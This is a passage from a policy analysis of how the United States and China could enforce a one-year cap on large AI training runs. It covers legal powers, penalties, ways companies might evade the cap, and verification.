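Both suspensions were about to expire in November 2026. BIS extended its suspension until January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry extended its suspension to the same date, in a short statement that gave no other details. China then extended a separate suspension of mineral controls to January 27 (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026).

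The matching dates suggest that two rivals can coordinate administrative acts closely without a treaty. They also make retaliation easy, since a government that feels cheated can let its suspension lapse. An AI agreement could copy this design, with orders to companies in both countries that expire on the same day unless both governments renew them.

The truce is only a partial precedent, however. Each government promised to stop enforcing one of its own rules, and the other could check this by reading an official announcement. A training cap would require Chinese officials to restrain Chinese companies, usually where outsiders could not see it. Even under the rare earth promise, China's earlier controls from April 2025 stayed in force, so officials could still obstruct exports by delaying licenses without breaking the published suspension.

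### Weak points in Chinese enforcement

Local governments are supposed to help enforce national rules, but many of them are paying for AI development. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers subsidies to companies that rent computing power to develop large models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises that the city has more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total. An official whose city had subsidized a training run might hesitate to report it for breaking a cap. The central government could reduce this problem by sending its own inspectors to the few relevant companies.

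Enforcement is also uneven. Xinhua reported that during the 2026 campaign, Beijing's regulators concentrated on improving content-review systems, while Shanghai's pushed platforms to audit themselves. Such differences may be sensible, but they also let officials punish one company and quietly warn another. The published totals are of little help to outsiders because they conflict. 李 gives more than 6 million pieces of content removed in the first phase, while 羊城派 gives about 5.6 million since the campaign began. The total for the whole campaign cannot be smaller than the total for its first phase, so the 5.6 million probably covers only the second phase.

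Chinese courts do little to check officials. A company can sue over a particular fine or closure order, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in defense and foreign affairs, as well as rules of general application. Officials could argue that a cap agreed with Washington belongs in either category. A company also has little to sue over when an instruction is given in a meeting, and a developer that needs the CAC to approve its next product has good reason not to try. This helps an American negotiator because a Chinese judge is unlikely to suspend the cap. The drawback is that lawsuits in China are also unlikely to expose weak enforcement, whereas Anthropic's case against the Pentagon put internal memos and emails on the public record.

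Beijing has so far tolerated the open release of model weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs, so officials presumably did not think the risk was unacceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks that models' growing hacking abilities might. The October draft keeps this choice open by excluding technology that is already public and offering simple licensing for open-source exports. If Beijing later agreed to bar transfers of weights, it could stop only new releases.

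Some developers belong to the state or have close ties to it. China Telecom, a state-owned company, trains its own large models, and China Mobile, also state-owned, is the largest shareholder in the AI company iFlytek. Party leaders can give orders to such companies more easily than to private ones, but might also be tempted to exempt them. Military and intelligence laboratories would be the hardest to check, since they do not offer services to the public and so have no reason to appear in the CAC's filings.

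Chinese companies also train models abroad, where Beijing does not approve the data centers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on overseas data centers were delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Beijing could still give orders to the parent company, but Washington has some independent influence over this overseas computing power and could ask data-center owners what their Chinese customers were doing.

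If American intelligence found a Chinese training run above the cap, officials in Washington might therefore not know whether Beijing had missed it or tolerated it. The years of trade in fentanyl precursors left the same doubt. Washington could test this by giving Beijing the company's name and the location, then seeing whether the run stopped within days. China has closed apps and canceled a $2 billion purchase when it wanted to, so a long delay would be fairly strong evidence that it did not want to act.

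### The two systems compared

| | United States, using existing powers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A letter under export law can take effect within minutes. A new rule or a DPA order would usually take longer. | A notice or private instruction can take effect within days. The fentanyl control took five months from promise to enforcement. |
| Reach | Strong over sending model weights abroad, doubtful over training at home | Strong over public services, chips and data centers. Officials can also press a company to stop training, but published weights are beyond recall. |
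| Proof of compliance | Company reports, subpoenas, court records and a free press, though the government could not share all of it with China | Filings and official statements, with few independent ways to check them |
| A company's remedies | A lawsuit in federal court, with much narrower review of export controls | An appeal or lawsuit over a specific penalty, which a company would rarely risk. Private lobbying is more realistic. |
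| Durability | A court, a new president or the expiry of the DPA could end the limit. | The limit could last for as long as the leadership wanted it, or end without a vote or a public explanation. |

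## A worked example of a one-year cap on large training runs

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents make a political commitment on March 1, 2027. For twelve months, neither country will permit a training run above 10^27 operations, ten times the figure in the earlier examples. Each government will tell the other about every run above 10^26. If one government asks about a suspected run, the other will give a first answer within 72 hours and a full one within 30 days. Rasser proposed similar deadlines for an American agency that would review dangerous models.

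### Choosing the number

The number comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, because developers rarely publish their own. Epoch AI puts the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the computing used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 around the end of 2025 and could have neared 5 × 10^27 a year later. The cap is about twice the largest run of known size, but only about a fifth of the largest run so far if the trend held.

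A cap at 10^26 would catch many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under other assumptions about investment. Some campaigners want a much lower limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

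Lower caps are harder to enforce. At the chip speed used earlier, a developer needs about 79,000 chips to perform 10^27 operations in a year, which would draw about 110 megawatts. For 10^24 operations, it needs about 79 chips, which fit in a small room. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a cap falls, finding hidden data centers is the first part of enforcement to fail.

The rest of the example depends on these assumptions:

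- The total for a model includes every stage of its training, plus the training of any earlier model whose weights the company started from.
- As in the earlier examples, a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour.
- The cap covers American and Chinese companies wherever they train, and anyone who trains inside either country. It does not cover the armed forces.
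- Five American developers could exceed the cap within the year: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. These are the five whose computing power Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates. One or two Chinese developers might come close.
- Congress has renewed Title I of the DPA until September 30, 2027.

### What a compute threshold misses

Governments already use training-compute thresholds. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. That makes 10^26 a convenient threshold for reports, because the companies in this example already have a reason to count the operations they use in training.

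Neither the European threshold nor Biden's revoked one covers inference, the computing that a finished model uses to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this is a serious gap, because a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer might match one trained with a hundred times as many operations. The hundredfold figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Such answers would be expensive to sell to millions of people, but a company could afford them for its own researchers, and that use matters most for an agreement meant to slow AI research.

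The cap also does not restrict most of a developer's research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with about a tenth of it going to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A developer under the cap could spend the year on experiments and start a much larger run the day the agreement ended. A one-year cap would therefore provide time for testing and further talks, but it would not keep the next generation of models small.

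### The American package, day by day

Officials would have to prepare most of the package before the signing. The timings below are based on the 2026 episodes where a precedent exists.

| Day | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Officials draft the orders, ask developers for comments and record why milder measures would not work. | Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. |
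| 0 | The presidents sign. The American president makes the DPA findings and declares an IEEPA emergency over foreign AI programs. | The president controls both steps. |
| 1 | BIS sends letters to the five developers, requiring a license to send abroad the weights or training code of any run above 10^26. | The June letter to Anthropic followed a scramble of about 24 hours, according to Rasser. |
| 4 | Commerce issues a DPA allocation order that diverts chips from runs above the cap to cyber defense and model testing. | There was no such order for AI in 2026. In April 2020, limits on mask exports took effect four days after a presidential memorandum. |
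| 5 | BIS demands reports under section 705 of the DPA, with answers due by day 35. | BIS needed 88 days to send its first AI survey under Biden, so it would have to write this one in advance. |
| 7 | Both governments confirm that their orders are in force, and the cap begins. | An assumption |
| 10 | A developer sues. | Anthropic sued six days after the Pentagon's formal designation. A customer sued 11 days after the June letter. |
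| 19 | Each developer signs a separate commitment to the government. | Anthropic's export dispute ended with promises after 18 days. |
| 27 | A judge rules on a preliminary injunction. | The San Francisco court took 17 days. |
| 31 to 60 | The State Department sends the text to Congress in its monthly report. | The Case-Zablocki Act |

The cap has to begin within days of the signing. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in this example. It could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 19 days, so a month's notice would give SpaceX time to complete one before the cap began.

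The developers sign separately to avoid breaking antitrust law, and their signatures would give officials something to rely on if Title I lapsed.

| What the agreement needs | Covered? | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the United States stay below the cap | Arguably | DPA allocation order, on safer ground if it diverts the chips than if it leaves them idle |
| American companies' runs abroad stay below the cap | Arguably | ECRA, if the company sends controlled code, weights or chips to the site. IEEPA, if it rents from a foreign company. |
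| Developers report runs above 10^26 | Yes | Section 705, because the reports help enforce the allocation order |
| Developers answer American officials who are handling a Chinese query | Yes | Section 705 |
| American officials pass the answer to Beijing | Arguably | Section 705, if the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense |
| Chinese officials visit the data center to check the answer | No | None. The agreement does not require this, though Beijing might ask for it. |

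### What a violator would pay

The maximum civil fines rise with inflation, but the 2025 amounts still apply in 2026. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the government shutdown left OMB without the price data for October 2025. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the 2025 amounts.

| Statute | Maximum civil fine for each violation | Maximum criminal penalty |
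|---|---|---|
| ECRA | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million, and 20 years in prison for a person |
| IEEPA | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million, and 20 years in prison for a person |
| DPA, Title I | None | $10,000, and one year in prison |

The domestic cap depends on the DPA, which has by far the weakest penalties. A company that trained above the cap in Texas and kept the model there would not have violated ECRA. A general federal law on criminal fines raises the DPA maximum to $200,000 for a company, but that is still trivial for a company doing training runs this large.

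Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, twice the cap. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run by dividing its operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Under this example's assumptions, the run takes 1.4 billion chip-hours and costs $2.8 billion. It would cost about $11 billion if chips ran at 15% of full speed and rented for $3 an hour, the least favorable values in Denain and Wu's main range.

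The gain is harder to estimate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion at an annual rate. If a better model raised that by 10% for one year, Anthropic would take in an extra $6.8 billion, or $4 billion after paying for the run. This leaves out the cost of serving the new customers, which could be large, since Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. It also leaves out the value of using the model to build the next one. A developer might hope for far more than 10%, since the combined annual revenue rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

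A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain. With a gain of $4 billion and a 50% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. The ECRA maximum is $374,474 per violation, which Anthropic earned in under three minutes that quarter. Even if the government could use that maximum and count each day of a 58-day run on a million chips as a separate violation, the fines would total about $22 million, less than 1% of the cost of the run.

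### Twice the value of what?

ECRA and IEEPA allow much larger fines when the violation is a large transaction. An illegal sale has a price, but a company that trains a model on its own chips sells nothing, so the government would have to decide what counts as the transaction.

If a court valued the run by its electricity, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the run would be worth about $156 million and the maximum fine would be $311 million. If it used the rental value of the computing time, the maximum would be $5.6 billion. If it used the price of the chips, a million at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 billion, although the company probably bought them lawfully before the cap existed. If the court found no transaction, the maximum would be the fixed amount.

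A developer that rents its chips could face a much larger fine than one that owns them, because its contract with the cloud company has a price. For identical runs, the maximum fines could be $5.6 billion for the renter and $374,474 for the owner. When a transaction has no clear value, BIS's penalty guidelines let it use the market value of the item or the economic benefit to the violator. That could produce a large fine for exporting a forbidden model's weights to Singapore, but not for training the model.

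Federal law also lets criminal courts fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the offense. In this example the maximum would be $13.6 billion, which would be enough. But prosecutors would have to prove the gain to a jury, and they would find it very hard to show how much of a company's revenue came from the second half of a training run.

### Stronger threats than a fine

BIS can also bar a company from taking part in exports. In April 2018 it did this to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran. ZTE halted its main operations within a month and agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the order lifted. An American AI developer would suffer less because it could still buy chips at home, but it could not send new models to its foreign data centers. If those centers earned a fifth of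 the $68 billion, the developer would be risking $13.6 billion a year to gain $4 billion.

BIS would need grounds for such an order, and either an export violation or certain criminal convictions, including conspiracy, would be enough. Conspiracy requires at least two people who agree to break the law, and a training run of this size takes more than one person.

Prison works differently from all of these, because the company receives most of the gain but the executive serves the sentence. The DPA's maximum is only one year, but a developer that hides a run also has to leave it out of its section 705 report, and a false statement to federal officials carries up to five years. Whoever signs the report would risk that longer sentence, and dozens of employees might know the report was false.

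If a developer broke the cap openly, the government could use the DPA to ask a court to order it to stop. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, and a judge can keep raising the daily fines until it complies. This is probably the best response to a company that claims the cap is illegal and trains anyway.

### A court frees one developer

Suppose the judge suspends the allocation order on day 27, but only for the developer that sued. The ruling would be public, so everyone would know at once. If that developer had a million chips and started a run the same day, it would pass the cap on day 56, perhaps before an appeals court ruled. The other four developers would still have to obey the order, and would probably file their own lawsuits within days.

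Officials might still be able to monitor training runs through the reporting requirement. It is a separate order with a firmer legal basis, so they should ask the judge to leave it in force. The agreement could also provide that an injunction does not count as a breach for 60 days, as long as the American government is appealing. Without such a clause, China could lawfully start its own run on day 28.

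### A developer trains in a third country

A developer could look for computing power abroad instead of suing. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there is plenty to rent. A run on 300,000 rented chips would pass the cap in about 96 days.

In some respects, American law is stronger against a training run abroad than against one at home. The developer would have to export its training code to the foreign site. If it rented from a foreign company, IEEPA would apply because of that company's interest in the contract, and the contract price would establish the value of the transaction. The data center's owner may well be American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and BIS could question them directly. DPA orders are less suitable,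 because it is doubtful that Title I covers a building in Malaysia.

The first sign would probably be a license application, or a large gap between the chips a developer pays for and the ones it reports. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a site that could break the cap within a year would use at least ten times that. Ownership records are less complete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China, leaving almost 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Those chips could form more than 40 groups, each able to break the cap in a year, though most of the chips presumably do ordinary work.

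A French or Emirati developer that carried out a large training run in its own country would not violate the agreement, because its government is not a party to it. The US government could deny the developer new chips, but to do more, the two governments would have to bring others into the agreement.

### A statute lapses midway

Title I expires on September 30, day 213, unless Congress renews it. Developers would know the date months ahead, so one could lawfully train a model to just below 10^27 operations over the summer, save it, and continue the same run on October 1. If the lapse lasted 43 days, as it did in 2025, a million chips could add about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

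If the reports showed that several developers had paused runs at 9 × 10^26 in September, officials would have a warning and could guess the reason. They would have the signed commitments from day 19 and the controls on sending weights abroad, but no clear authority to stop a run in Texas. Bullock and colleagues mention that section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might also let a president shut down computers in a national emergency. They think the government is unlikely to use this power, and a court would probably be hostile to closing a data center under a law written for radio.

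The safer course is to have the agreement end, or come up for renewal, on the day the statute does.

### The Chinese package

Beijing could move about as fast. The State Council would approve the commitment, and the ministries responsible for industry and the internet would publish a notice with the same number and counting rule. The notice could take effect two days later, as the 2021 limit on children's gaming did. Officials would summon the leading developers that week, demand lists of their large runs and warn that a violator could lose its apps or data-center approvals. They would send Washington the text of the notice and, by day 35, the first list of runs.

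At first the cap would barely constrain Chinese developers. In an Epoch AI list that runs to about mid-2025, the highest figure for a Chinese model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Chinese runs also grew fivefold a year, they would reach 10^27 around mid-2027, partway through the agreement. Hardware would limit them too. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and would need about nine months to complete a run at the cap. Trump's objection in September 2026, that the United States would be slowing down from a lead, would therefore fully apply.

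American officials would mainly doubt the Chinese list of runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves, and here they would also pass through officials who want those companies to succeed. For the first few months, a list with nothing above the cap would probably be accurate, but only because few Chinese developers could have exceeded it. American officials would learn more from a query about a specific site. If they sent one in the summer and Chinese officials replied within 72 hours with chip counts that matched American intelligence, later lists would be easier to believe.

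Chinese officials would have less reason to doubt the American list, since an executive could go to prison for falsifying it. They would doubt the allocation order, because an American judge could stop the United States from keeping its promise. They would have imposed their own limit by day 7, but would have to wait until about day 27 for the judge's decision.
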